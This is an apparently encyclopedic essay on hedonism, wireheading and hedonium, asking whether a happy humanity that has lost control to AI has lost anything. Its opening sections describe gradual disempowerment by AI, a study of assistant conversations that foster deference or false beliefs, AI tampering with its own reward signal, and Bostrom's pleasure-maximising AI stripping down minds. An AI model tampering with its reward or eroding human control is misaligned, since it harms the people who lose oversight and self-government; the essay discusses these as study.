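# Wireheading, hedonium and the hedonist defence of contented dependence on AI

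## The claim that a happy humanity dependent on AI has lost nothing

Hedonism about welfare is the view that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it, and only pain or displeasure makes it go worse. It is among the oldest theories of the good life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, the earliest written record of hedonist ideas may come from the Cārvāka, an Indian school whose tradition began around 600 BCE. These ideas were really popular only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill built a moral theory on them. Few philosophers accept hedonism now. Critics often point out that it seems to lead to wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, and to hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter arranged to yield as much pleasure as possible from given resources.

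Hedonism also bears on a less exotic future, contented dependence, in which AI systems do the work and make the decisions while humans live comfortably and happily, with no way to go back to running things themselves. Many people feel that humanity would then have lost a great deal. A hedonist can answer that if everyone is happy, humanity has lost nothing.

### How contented dependence could come about

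Suppose that a century from now food, housing and medicine arrive reliably and no human helps to supply them. Parliaments still meet to vote on proposals that AI systems draft, budget and carry out, but members never reject one because none of them could say what would happen if they did. Most people hardly follow the proceedings. They have friends, gardens, good health and long free afternoons. If a few of them wanted the old arrangements back, nobody alive would know how to run them.

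Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could gradually and effectively irreversibly lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Societies serve human interests partly because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because societies need people to function. An economy that runs on human workers has to keep those workers fed and trained, whatever anyone votes for. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue whatever a market or bureaucracy already rewards, but more powerfully, which would widen existing mismatches with what people want. These losses reinforce each other, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people spend and vote.

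*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and revise goals. It describes the gradual loss of that control as the result of local delegations that accumulate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. A hospital, for example, does nothing wrong by adopting a better diagnostic system. In extreme versions, people lose some of their capacity to set goals as well as their capacity to reach them, which may be how a population could lose control without minding much.

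Ordinary reliance on machines falls well short of this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. People delegate all the time while keeping the power to change the rules, and they can have a say without supervising every machine. But they can also keep formal authority after losing real influence, as in the imaginary parliament above. Sienicki and Sienicki note that permanently disempowered humans might be numerous and prosperous.

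It is unclear how likely any of this is. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in its article *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. The argument for gradual disempowerment also does not guarantee that people will end up happy, since they might be poor or dead. 80,000 Hours worries about AI systems with no conscious experience gradually replacing humanity, and about fierce competition among digital agents. Contented dependence is the kindest of these outcomes, but it is the hard case for a theory of value because the usual complaints about a bad future do not apply.

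### Welfare, pleasure and the total

Something can be good for a person without being good overall. Chris Heathwood's *Hedonism*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a benefit that goes to someone who does not deserve it. The recipient's life improves, but the world may not be any better. According to welfarism, the two kinds of good are linked, because how good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go for those who live them. A welfarist still needs an account of what makes a life go well, and hedonism is one.

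Hedonism about welfare is easily confused with psychological hedonism, the thesis that only pleasure and pain ever move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that Bentham asserted both in the first two sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. Psychological hedonism looks false, because parents want their children to be happy for the children's sake, and soldiers have thrown themselves on grenades. Hedonism about welfare could still be true, because it concerns what benefits people, whatever they want. A hedonist about welfare can therefore grant that people who depend on AI badly want to govern themselves, and still deny that they are worse off for not doing so, provided that the frustration never hurts.

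Hedonism does not favour crude pleasures such as eating chocolate, since it also counts the pleasure of solving a problem or falling in love. Hedonists agree that knowledge, friendship and freedom usually improve a life, but they think these things are good only as means to pleasure. On their view, someone who would have the same pleasure without freedom would lose nothing by giving it up.

Bentham, on Heathwood's reading, took the value of a pleasure in itself to depend on its intensity and its duration alone. Adding up over everyone gives a total:

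$$V = \sum_i \int \big[\,p_i(t) - d_i(t)\,\big]\,dt$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the intensity of the pleasure that being $i$ feels at time $t$, and $d_i(t)$ is the intensity of its pain or displeasure. The integral runs over that being's life, and the sum runs over every being that ever feels anything, including animals and, if any are sentient, AI systems. Total hedonistic utilitarianism is the view that we ought to maximise $V$. It goes well beyond hedonism, since someone can think that only pleasure benefits a person without thinking that we must maximise the sum of it.

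If eight billion people each live eighty years at an average net pleasure level of 1, in arbitrary units, the total is 640 billion. If AI systems run everything and the average rises to 2, with the same population and lifespans, the total doubles. The formula has no term for who is in charge, so dependence on AI does not in itself lower the total.

### What would count as a catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues class the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe. Whether contented dependence counts as one depends on the definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as "the destruction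 of humanity's longterm potential". Both definitions cover any event or process that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become.

Whether humanity has fallen short of what it could have become depends on the measure used. The word "desirable" does not appear in Bostrom's original 2002 wording, which the Alignment Forum quotes on its page *Existential risk*, and its later addition suggests that the measure involves values. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes. One can recognise the first two, extinction and permanent technological stagnation, from a description of events alone. The third, "flawed realization", covers futures in which humanity reaches full technological maturity but irreversibly makes poor use of it. Bostrom says that putting a future in this class takes a value judgment, and so does putting one in the fourth class, the later ruin of a future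 that started well. His examples of flawed realization include a rich civilization of machines with no consciousness, a vast population of minds far less happy than they could have been, and a vast population of very happy minds with some other crucial ingredient missing. The last example fits contented dependence well if the missing ingredient is having a say in one's own future, but a hedonist will reply that happiness is the only ingredient.

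Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what "potential" could mean. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves rejects this definition using the case of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future remains possible, so potential in this sense has hardly shrunk, yet the takeover looks like exactly the kind of event that the concept of existential catastrophe is meant to cover. Greaves concludes that losing potential is best understood as losing expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. Nobody can calculate that without first deciding what has value. Arguing that contented dependence must be bad because it destroys humanity's potential therefore assumes the point that a hedonist disputes.

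### The defence in four steps

The argument that nothing has gone missing runs as follows.

1. How good an outcome is depends only on how well the lives in it go for those who live them.
2. How well a life goes depends only on how it feels, that is, on its pleasure and pain.
3. The lives of humans in contented dependence feel as good as the lives of people today, or better.
4. So nothing of value is lost when humanity comes to live in contented dependence.

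Some philosophers reject the opening premise, welfarism. W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought hardly anyone would hesitate to call the first better. Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, saw the human future as a vast shared project, and thought the shape of its history matters in a way that the quality of life at any one time cannot capture. On this view, a happy population that has abandoned the project has lost a great deal.

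The best support for the second premise, the hedonist one, comes from a test that Heathwood describes. Pluralists about welfare hold that several things, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, each make a life go better. The test is to imagine someone who has everything on the pluralists' lists and enjoys none of it. It can seem odd to insist that this person has benefited. The test gives the defence some force when applied to self-government, since many people don't enjoy parts of it, such as committee meetings. But it supports less than hedonists need. It may show that a good must engage a person in order to benefit them, but an enjoyed achievement could still be worth more than the enjoyment alone.

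Other theories of welfare can replace this premise. On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, so the defence requires that dependent humans want little that AI systems cannot give them. After a few generations of comfort, that might well be true. The defence is harder to make on a pluralist theory. Heathwood's list of typical pluralist goods includes health, love, friendship, aesthetic appreciation, achievement and freedom. Contented dependence could supply the first four in quantity, but it is doubtful whether it could supply achievement or freedom. A pluralist could argue that the gains outweigh the losses, but this conclusion is weaker than the one in step 4 because it admits that there were losses.

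Whether dependent lives would feel good is a question of fact, and there is little evidence so far. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with long-term empowerment, though they also allow that people may have a robust desire to defer.

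A thumbs-up does not show that a user has a happy life, and some of the most reliant users were not content. Some showed acute distress at the thought of message limits, and others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. A defender of dependence could call the message limits a fixable problem. Sharma and colleagues also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment. On their account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. The welfarist defence in effect treats self-government as another skill that technology can replace without loss.

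Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs qualifying. If there were far fewer humans, or if the AI systems doing the work were sentient and suffered, total happiness could fall even while every human felt wonderful. The conclusion also depends on what dependence is compared with. Step 3 compares it with people's lives today, while Bostrom's test compares it with what the future could have been. By that test, a total hedonistic utilitarian might call contented dependence a catastrophe, but because its inhabitants are nowhere near happy enough rather than because they no longer govern themselves.

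Critics of the claim have a stronger argument from uncertainty about value. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes, and points out that humanity could agree unanimously on one and still choose badly. Because we may be confused about what matters, the ability to recognise mistakes and change course is very valuable, and contented dependence gives it up. Hedonists can accept this as a reason for caution, since they might be wrong, but it does not show that hedonism is false.

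### The objection from extreme cases

The hedonist defence of contented dependence on AI assumes that how a life feels is all that makes it good. If that is true, a wireheaded life could be better than any recognisably human one, and a universe of hedonium could be better than a universe of people. Most people find those conclusions unacceptable.

Someone who raises this objection may intend it as a reductio, an argument against a view that derives an unacceptable conclusion from it. If the reductio succeeds, hedonism is false and the hedonist defence fails. Everyone's happiness would then not be enough to show that humanity has lost nothing, though that could still be true for some other reason.

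The objection can also be a claim about dependence. On this view, people who depend on AI keep their pleasure but lose the work and choices that used to produce it, and the wirehead has lost more of the same things. If so, whatever is wrong with wireheading is also wrong, to a lesser degree, with contented dependence. This argument would show a real loss, which the reductio alone cannot, but only if the happiness of people with friends and gardens resembles the wirehead's in the respect that makes wireheading objectionable.

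## Wireheading: pleasure produced directly in the brain

A wirehead gets pleasure without the meals, friendships or finished jobs that would normally produce it. Larry Niven coined the word in his 1969 science fiction novella *Death by Ecstasy*. Wireheads in his stories have an implant that stimulates the pleasure centres of the brain, and they usually die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven modelled them on rats in real laboratory experiments, though the accounts of those rats dying are mostly legend.

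Wireheading differs from Robert Nozick's experience machine in that it need not involve false beliefs. Someone floating in Nozick's tank might seem to be writing a great novel and would believe that the novel existed, whereas a wirehead may know that the good feeling comes from electrical stimulation. Drugs are closer to wireheading because they also act on the brain, but they travel through the blood, affect much else on the way and often work less well with repeated use. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, say that electrical stimulation doesn't lose its effect in this way because it excites neurons directly. AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean an AI system's tampering with its own reward signal, which need not involve any pleasure.

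### Olds and Milner's rats

The discovery began in 1953, when James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, misplaced an electrode meant for a region of the rat midbrain that controls sleep. Olds described the experiments in a 1956 magazine article, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces. A rat in a large box got a mild electric pulse to the brain whenever it went to corner A, and it kept going back. The next day it was even keener, and the experimenters could steer it almost anywhere in the box by rewarding each step in the right direction. They then withheld food for a day and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms, giving it a pulse halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to the halfway point and always stopped there without reaching the food.

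To measure how strong the effect was, Olds and Milner let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The first rat learned within a few minutes and settled at about one press every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, which is much calmer behaviour than the legend describes. Olds and Milner (1954) used a cautious term in their title, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. "Positive reinforcement" means only that an animal repeats whatever produces it, but two years later Olds was writing about "pleasure centers".

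*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later reported more striking results. Rats had a pedal that gave at most half a second of current per press. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus, rats often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and one part of the midbrain produced rates as high as 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and carried on at the same rate. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to get more stimulation, and they put up with more pain for it than other rats would for food after 24 hours without eating.

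Olds used a maze to test whether the rats' behaviour was only a compulsion brought on by being in a small box. Rats that ran the maze for brain stimulation took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth, with no stimulation beforehand. They evidently remembered the stimulation and went to get it. But stimulation was not irresistible at every site. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for a whole day.

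Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Olds and Milner never measured starvation in their rats, because they killed the animals to examine their brains. The legend that the rats starved to death in bliss nevertheless appears in Turchin and Denkenberger's own introduction. They know of only one experiment in which rats did starve themselves for stimulation, which Routtenberg described in 1964. The experimenters in that study measured weight loss and kept the rats alive to the end.

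### Patients with electrodes

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath, of Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of patients institutionalised with epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, Heath hoped to find where in the brain these disorders arose and perhaps cure them by stimulating the right place. His best-known patient was a depressed and suicidal young man whom he called B-19. The implant was meant partly to change B-19's sexual orientation, which was plainly unethical. In one three-hour session B-19 stimulated himself some 1,500 times. A web biography, *Robert Heath*, quotes the paper in which Moan and Heath reported that he felt "an almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and protested vigorously when they disconnected him.

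Not everyone who pressed the button was euphoric. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, described two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) includes a man with narcolepsy who for 17 weeks carried a small stimulator that counted his presses. The button he used most made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and was often impatient and anxious. That button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which would be a sufficient reason to press it.

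*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes the bleakest case, a 48-year-old woman with intractable pain and an electrode in her right thalamus. She found the stimulation erotic, although short bursts at full strength did not produce an orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the fingertip that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Over two years she also developed attacks of anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of compulsive drinking of fluids and almost complete inactivity. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) mentions a similar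 2005 report about a man.

If wireheading is like this, hedonists have no reason to recommend it. The woman's life had little in it apart from the stimulator, and it was also full of distress.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, with Terry Robinson and later Morten Kringelbach, has argued that brains handle wanting and liking separately. Liking is the pleasure, while wanting, in their sense, is a pull that makes a reward hard to ignore and drives an animal to pursue it. The two normally go together, so someone who keeps reaching for the chocolates is usually enjoying them. But stimulating the brain with an electrode can produce wanting without liking, so that an animal may work very hard for something it does not enjoy.

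To test this, researchers need a measure of liking that does not depend on how hard an animal works. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes one based on facial reactions. Human babies, apes and rats all lick their lips or make similar tongue movements when they taste something sweet, and gape or shake their heads when they taste something bitter. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, a classic site for self-stimulation. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal but showed no more signs of liking sugar than before, and if anything reacted as though it had turned bitter.

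Work on dopamine, a chemical messenger that many people still associate with pleasure, gives similar results. Rats that have lost about 99% of the relevant dopamine neurons react to sweetness as happily as before. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to sweet tastes. Raising dopamine increases motivation but has no reliable effect on pleasure. Rats work harder for sugar without liking it more, and some Parkinson's patients on high doses of dopamine-like drugs gamble or shop compulsively without reporting intense pleasure.

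Other interventions do increase liking. Opioid drugs injected into "hedonic hotspots" in a rat's brain can at least double its positive reactions to sugar. Each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre, and the one in the nucleus accumbens, which is central to reward, occupies only about a tenth of that structure. When injected further back in the nucleus accumbens, the same drugs halve the positive reactions to sugar but can still make the rat want to eat more. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge suggests that intense pleasures may be rarer than intense desires because the circuits for liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are robust. This may help to explain why electrodes seem to produce wanting much more readily than pleasure.

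Berridge and Kringelbach reread the human cases with this distinction in mind. They note that Heath never quoted B-19 as saying the stimulation felt pleasant, and that the stimulation made him want sex rather than serving as a substitute for it. This is partly an argument from silence, and Moan and Heath did write of euphoria, but in their own words rather than the patient's. Berridge and Kringelbach say this was usual in claims about "pleasure electrodes".

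More recent implants fit the reinterpretation better. In a 2008 study of nucleus accumbens stimulation for depression, the researchers reported that they saw no liking effects, and patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. When it came on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see it the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. In another case, from 2003, a woman with an electrode in a different region became infatuated with two neurologists and went on clothes-buying binges. But as the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money.

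The theory has a weakness that matters to hedonists. Berridge and Kringelbach themselves think that facial reactions can occur without any conscious feeling, even in people, so a rat that licks its lips more often may not be feeling more pleasure. They also leave open whether some electrodes produce real pleasure, and they accept that some relieve pain or distress. Kringelbach has seen dramatic relief in patients with chronic pain when the current is turned on. For a hedonist, such relief is a real benefit, though it falls far short of bliss.

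### Why compulsive pressing does not show bliss

People who use wireheading to argue against hedonism often have in mind the rat, or someone like Portenoy's patient. The rat's 7,000 presses an hour show how much it wants the next pulse, but not how much it enjoys it. Hedonists value how good the stimulation feels, so they would rate a life of intense craving and little enjoyment poorly. Someone who recoils from such a life may therefore be agreeing with hedonism.

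A hedonist could instead try to count the craving as pleasure. On an attitudinal theory, an experience is pleasant because its subject favours it, and 1,500 presses in three hours suggest that the subject does. But a person can badly want the next pulse without favouring the one they are having. Portenoy's patient asked her family to keep the stimulator from her, so her attitude to it was at best mixed.

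The philosophical case therefore requires a device that none of these patients clearly had, one that produces enormous, steady pleasure without craving or anxiety and does not weaken over time. Stipulating such a device is legitimate because a theory of what makes a life good should apply to lives that nobody has yet lived. The hotspots also suggest that acting directly on the brain can increase pleasure as well as desire. In early work on rats that Berridge and Kringelbach cite, using light to switch on neurons in one hotspot doubled the animals' positive reactions to sugar.

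Even then the pleasure was a response to sugar. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* compares pleasure to a gloss that the brain paints on to a sensation, and it is unclear what pleasure would be like without an underlying sensation. Rats do come to prefer a place where they have received hotspot injections, which suggests that the injections are rewarding even without sugar, but this preference could reflect wanting rather than liking.

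Stipulating the device also makes people's reactions to it harder to trust. Someone asked to imagine a blissful wirehead may still picture an ulcerated finger or a starving rat, and so object to suffering that the example rules out. The objection remains, because many people would still refuse a lifetime of pure bliss in a chair if they understood exactly what it involved. But the case against hedonism has to rest on that refusal, and the laboratory evidence adds little to it.

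### Wireheading as a threat to civilization

Turchin and Denkenberger are more concerned with what would happen if many people did this. They think wireheading is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself, because it is hard to imagine everyone taking it up at once. But it could contribute to a collapse if people stopped working, having children or looking after their health, and that collapse could lead to extinction. The dangerous version would be easy to use, spread as knowledge rather than as a substance police can seize, and do its damage slowly enough to become popular first. They also worry that unemployed people on a basic income would have less to occupy them and more reason to try it.

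Electrodes meet few of these conditions. When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote, deep brain stimulation cost $30,000 to $50,000 and carried about a 3% risk of bleeding in the brain. They also note that most people know about opiates and could get them, yet have no interest in starting. Their argument depends much more on future devices, such as brain implants that people already have for other reasons and could adjust for pleasure.

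Many of these dangers depend on people having work to do. Civilization suffers if wireheads neglect farms and power stations, unless something else is running those facilities. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves suggest that someone who was sure of food and care might choose constant bliss, at least in preference to suicide. If AI systems grew the food and did the nursing, some of the strongest practical arguments against wireheading would no longer apply. Other dangers would remain, including falling birth rates and brain damage.

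### Gradients of bliss and functional wireheads

Some people who want much more pleasure in the world think the image of the rat has damaged their cause's reputation. In the essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, the philosopher David Pearce complains that two images dominate the subject: soma, the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and the rat at its lever. Pearce wants to abolish suffering by genetic engineering and replace it with "gradients of life-long, genetically pre-programmed well-being".

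The word "gradients" marks the difference from ordinary wireheading, in which a person feels equally wonderful whatever happens. According to Pearce, ups and downs of mood carried useful information for our ancestors. Fear, for example, helps an animal avoid danger. Pearce also thinks that each person's mood fluctuates around a set-point, which natural selection has kept low because discontented animals left more offspring. He thinks genetic engineering could raise it. On an invented scale, someone whose mood now ranges from −10 to +10 might then range from +70 to +90. They would never suffer, but a bad idea would still feel worse than a good one, so they could still learn, love people and change their minds.

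Pearce also claims that pleasure itself never grows dull, and cites brain stimulation as the proof. Olds's rats did keep pressing at the same rates for months, but they may have kept wanting the stimulation without enjoying it as much as before. Pearce mentions the distinction between wanting and liking in the same essay, but still infers unending bliss from such behaviour.

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson accepts the word "wireheading" and tries to design a good form of it. *Wireheading Done Right* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement that stimulants or anticipation produce, slow euphoria is the ease of a massage or an opioid, and spiritual euphoria comes with a changed view of the big picture. Drugs are a poor way to sustain the first two, because repeated use weakens the effect and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling. Even a method without those drawbacks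 could trap people in one kind of euphoria. Someone always in the fast kind, for example, might care about nothing beyond the next few hours.

Gómez-Emilsson's solution is to rewire the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria gradually makes that kind harder to feel and another kind easier. He imagines two wireheads, Link and Leona, who are full of energy in the morning, creative and philosophical in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They always feel wonderful but never feel compelled to stay in one state, so they hold down jobs and keep their friends.

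The proposal draws on data from a social network. Gómez-Emilsson analysed how hundreds of thousands of its users moved between 176 self-reported emotions, and found that most moods drift back towards a person's usual level, while a few, such as feeling "blessed" or "loved", tend to come before longer happy spells. These findings describe how moods follow one another in ordinary people, but nobody has shown that anyone could engineer the cycle Link and Leona enjoy.

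A good wirehead, on this account, also has an accurate picture of the world, produces information that others find useful, resists mind control, can get out of mental loops and makes other people happier. Gómez-Emilsson includes many of these traits because he fears that happy people who could not earn a living would lose out to "pure replicators". These are agents that put everything into surviving and multiplying and do not care how anyone feels, including themselves.

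### Does a hedonist have reason to prefer the gradients?

Most readers will find Link and Leona's lives more attractive than a lifetime in a chair with a wire. A strict hedonist can agree, but needs a reason that comes down to pleasure. Safety and durability supply an obvious one. If a uniform wirehead feels pleasure of intensity $c$ for $T_w$ years, and someone on a gradient averages $\bar{p}$ for $T_g$ years, with no pain in either life, then the gradient contains more pleasure only if

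$$\bar{p}\,T_g > c\,T_w.$$

If a wirehead lives at intensity 100 but dies of neglect after five years, the total is 500. A gradient life that averages 80 for eighty years totals 6,400. But if machines keep the wirehead healthy for eighty years, its total rises to 8,000. If $c$ is the most intense pleasure that a brain can sustain, a life that varies must average less than $c$, so it can exceed the total of a wirehead kept at $c$ only by lasting longer.

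A total hedonistic utilitarian has a further reason to prefer a functional wirehead to a person slumped in a chair, because the functional wirehead can make other people happier. This may be a strong reason for the foreseeable future. Another reason is exploration. Gómez-Emilsson wants wireheads to keep searching for new states of consciousness, and if the best pleasures are still undiscovered, it would be foolish for everybody to settle for the first good one. But the first reason lasts only until other people no longer need the help, and the second only until a few explorers, or machines, have found the best state and everyone else can have it.

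John Stuart Mill gave hedonists another reply by holding that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, even in smaller amounts. On that view, the pleasures of thought and friendship could make Link and Leona's lives better than the wirehead's, however much pleasure each life contains. A hedonist who, like Bentham, counts only intensity and duration cannot give this reply.

Pearce opens the essay with a remark that the Dalai Lama made to neuroscientists in 2005. The Dalai Lama said he would be the first patient for a risk-free electrode that freed him from negative emotions, provided that it did not impair "intelligence and the critical mind". A strict hedonist would also want the electrode to be risk-free, but would have no reason to insist on keeping intelligence and the critical mind intact if a duller mind felt just as good for just as long and nobody else was less happy as a result.

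## Hedonium: matter arranged to produce the most pleasure

The Dalai Lama would accept an electrode only if it did not affect intelligence and the critical mind. Someone who wants to get the most pleasure from a limited supply of energy has a reason to drop that condition, because critical thinking uses energy that could give another mind pleasure. This reasoning leads to hedonium, matter that would think, remember or talk only if doing so produced more pleasure.

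The *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the term to the researcher Carl Shulman. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considered very efficient computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using much less energy. Shulman asked whether hardware built for pleasure could produce as much pleasure per joule as hardware built for pain could produce pain, and called the first hedonium and the second dolorium.

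"Utilitronium" is an older and looser word. It had a wiki page on LessWrong (2010), a forum about rationality and AI, two years before Shulman's essay. Some people use it as a synonym for hedonium, while others use it for whatever matter best realises a given set of values. Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* gives the example of an AI that wanted only paperclips, which would regard paperclips as utilitronium in the broader sense. For more complex values, according to the same entry, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best. Pluralists, who think welfare consists of several different goods, therefore could not recommend any single substance.

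Hedonium is also often described as uniform. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, describes relatively homogeneous matter and energy optimised for raw bliss, and a LessWrong entry calls hedonium a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness. But uniformity is a prediction about what the most efficient arrangement would look like. If minds that fall in love and write string quartets turned out to produce pleasure most efficiently, hedonium would be made of such minds. Bostrom has given reasons to expect something much barer.

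### How an optimiser would strip down a mind

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximise pleasure. The AI turns matter into "computronium", arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and runs euphoric digital minds on it. To get more pleasure from the same hardware, it then leaves out or simplifies whatever it can.

Hedonium might simulate only the reward circuitry, without memory, sensory perception, language or executive function (the capacity to plan and control impulses). If reward circuitry took up 1% of the computation in a whole mind, the hardware for one whole mind could run a hundred such circuits. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a reason to think that much of the brain is dispensable. A lot of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet totally blind people seem to be just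 as aware as people with excellent sight. But blind people still have the rest of their minds, and the rats with the tiny hedonic hotspots had otherwise intact brains.

The AI can also use a less detailed simulation of the parts it keeps. A detailed model of a neuron tracks electrical currents across its membrane many times a millisecond. If pleasure depends only on the overall activity of large groups of neurons, the AI can calculate that activity directly, without simulating the currents in each neuron.

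A lookup table saves more computation. It stores the answers to common calculations, as a printed table of logarithms does, so that the AI can read an answer instead of recalculating it. This helps most when many minds are in nearly the same state, as minds that only feel bliss probably would be. But if a mind went through the same second of euphoria over and over, the AI could store the whole second and replay it with hardly any computation, and it is unclear whether a replay would feel good, or feel like anything.

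Bostrom's last suggestion is that many minds might share most of the machinery they run on. Whether this would multiply pleasure depends on how we count experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If identical experiences counted only once, a galaxy of hedonium made of copies of the best possible moment would contain no more pleasure than a single copy. But Bostrom also argues that some systems whose processes run partly in parallel have a fractional number of identical experiences, so a thousand minds that share most of their machinery might contain far less than a thousand minds' worth of pleasure.

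The AI in Bostrom's example takes only shortcuts that preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. If that definition is wrong, the AI could fill a galaxy with hardware that feels nothing and count this as a complete success.

### The most pleasure may not be the most intense

People who picture hedonium often imagine the most intense bliss that is physically possible. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman's essay, points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, which might come from many instances of milder pleasure. Suppose it takes $c(p)$ units of energy an hour to keep one mind at intensity $p$. An optimiser with $E$ units an hour can run $E/c(p)$ minds, so its hourly total is

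$$V = E\,\frac{p}{c(p)}.$$

The best intensity is the one that gives the most pleasure per unit of energy. Suppose running a mind at intensity $p$ takes $c(p) = a + bp^2$ units of energy, where $a$ is the energy needed to run the mind at all and $bp^2$ is the extra energy needed to make it feel good, which rises ever more steeply. The best intensity is then $\sqrt{a/b}$, which is 10 if $a$ is 100 and $b$ is 1. In that case, 1,010,000 units of energy could run 100 minds at intensity 100, for a total pleasure of 10,000, or 5,050 minds at intensity 10, for a total of 50,500.

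Under these assumptions, everything that Bostrom's AI leaves out of the mind lowers $a$, which in turn lowers the optimal intensity of pleasure. Hedonium might then be an immense number of very simple minds, each feeling only slight pleasure.

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about robots that spread from planet to planet making pleasure. If better experiences took disproportionately more resources, the robots would produce more total pleasure from a mix of mediocre experiences than from perfecting each planet. Over a limited period, they would move closer to perfection, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. If intense pleasure instead took few resources relative to the amount of pleasure it produced, the robots would concentrate on extreme bliss. Nobody knows how many resources different intensities of pleasure would require.

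### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources but might have very rich minds. They prefer this term to Nozick's "utility monster", which they consider pejorative. Nozick's monster gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it.

A digital super-beneficiary could need much less energy than a human. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A digital mind could also feel more pleasure than a human. Hunger limits how much humans enjoy eating, and boredom reduces most pleasures with repetition, but an engineer could leave such limits out of a digital mind.

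Hedonium's pleasures might also be stronger than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection favoured more intense pain than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter offers a comparable gain. Engineers could make minds whose pleasures are as strong as the worst human torments. This argument assumes that the strength of a feeling matches the strength of the behaviour it motivates, which is doubtful if wanting and liking are separate processes, as Berridge thinks.

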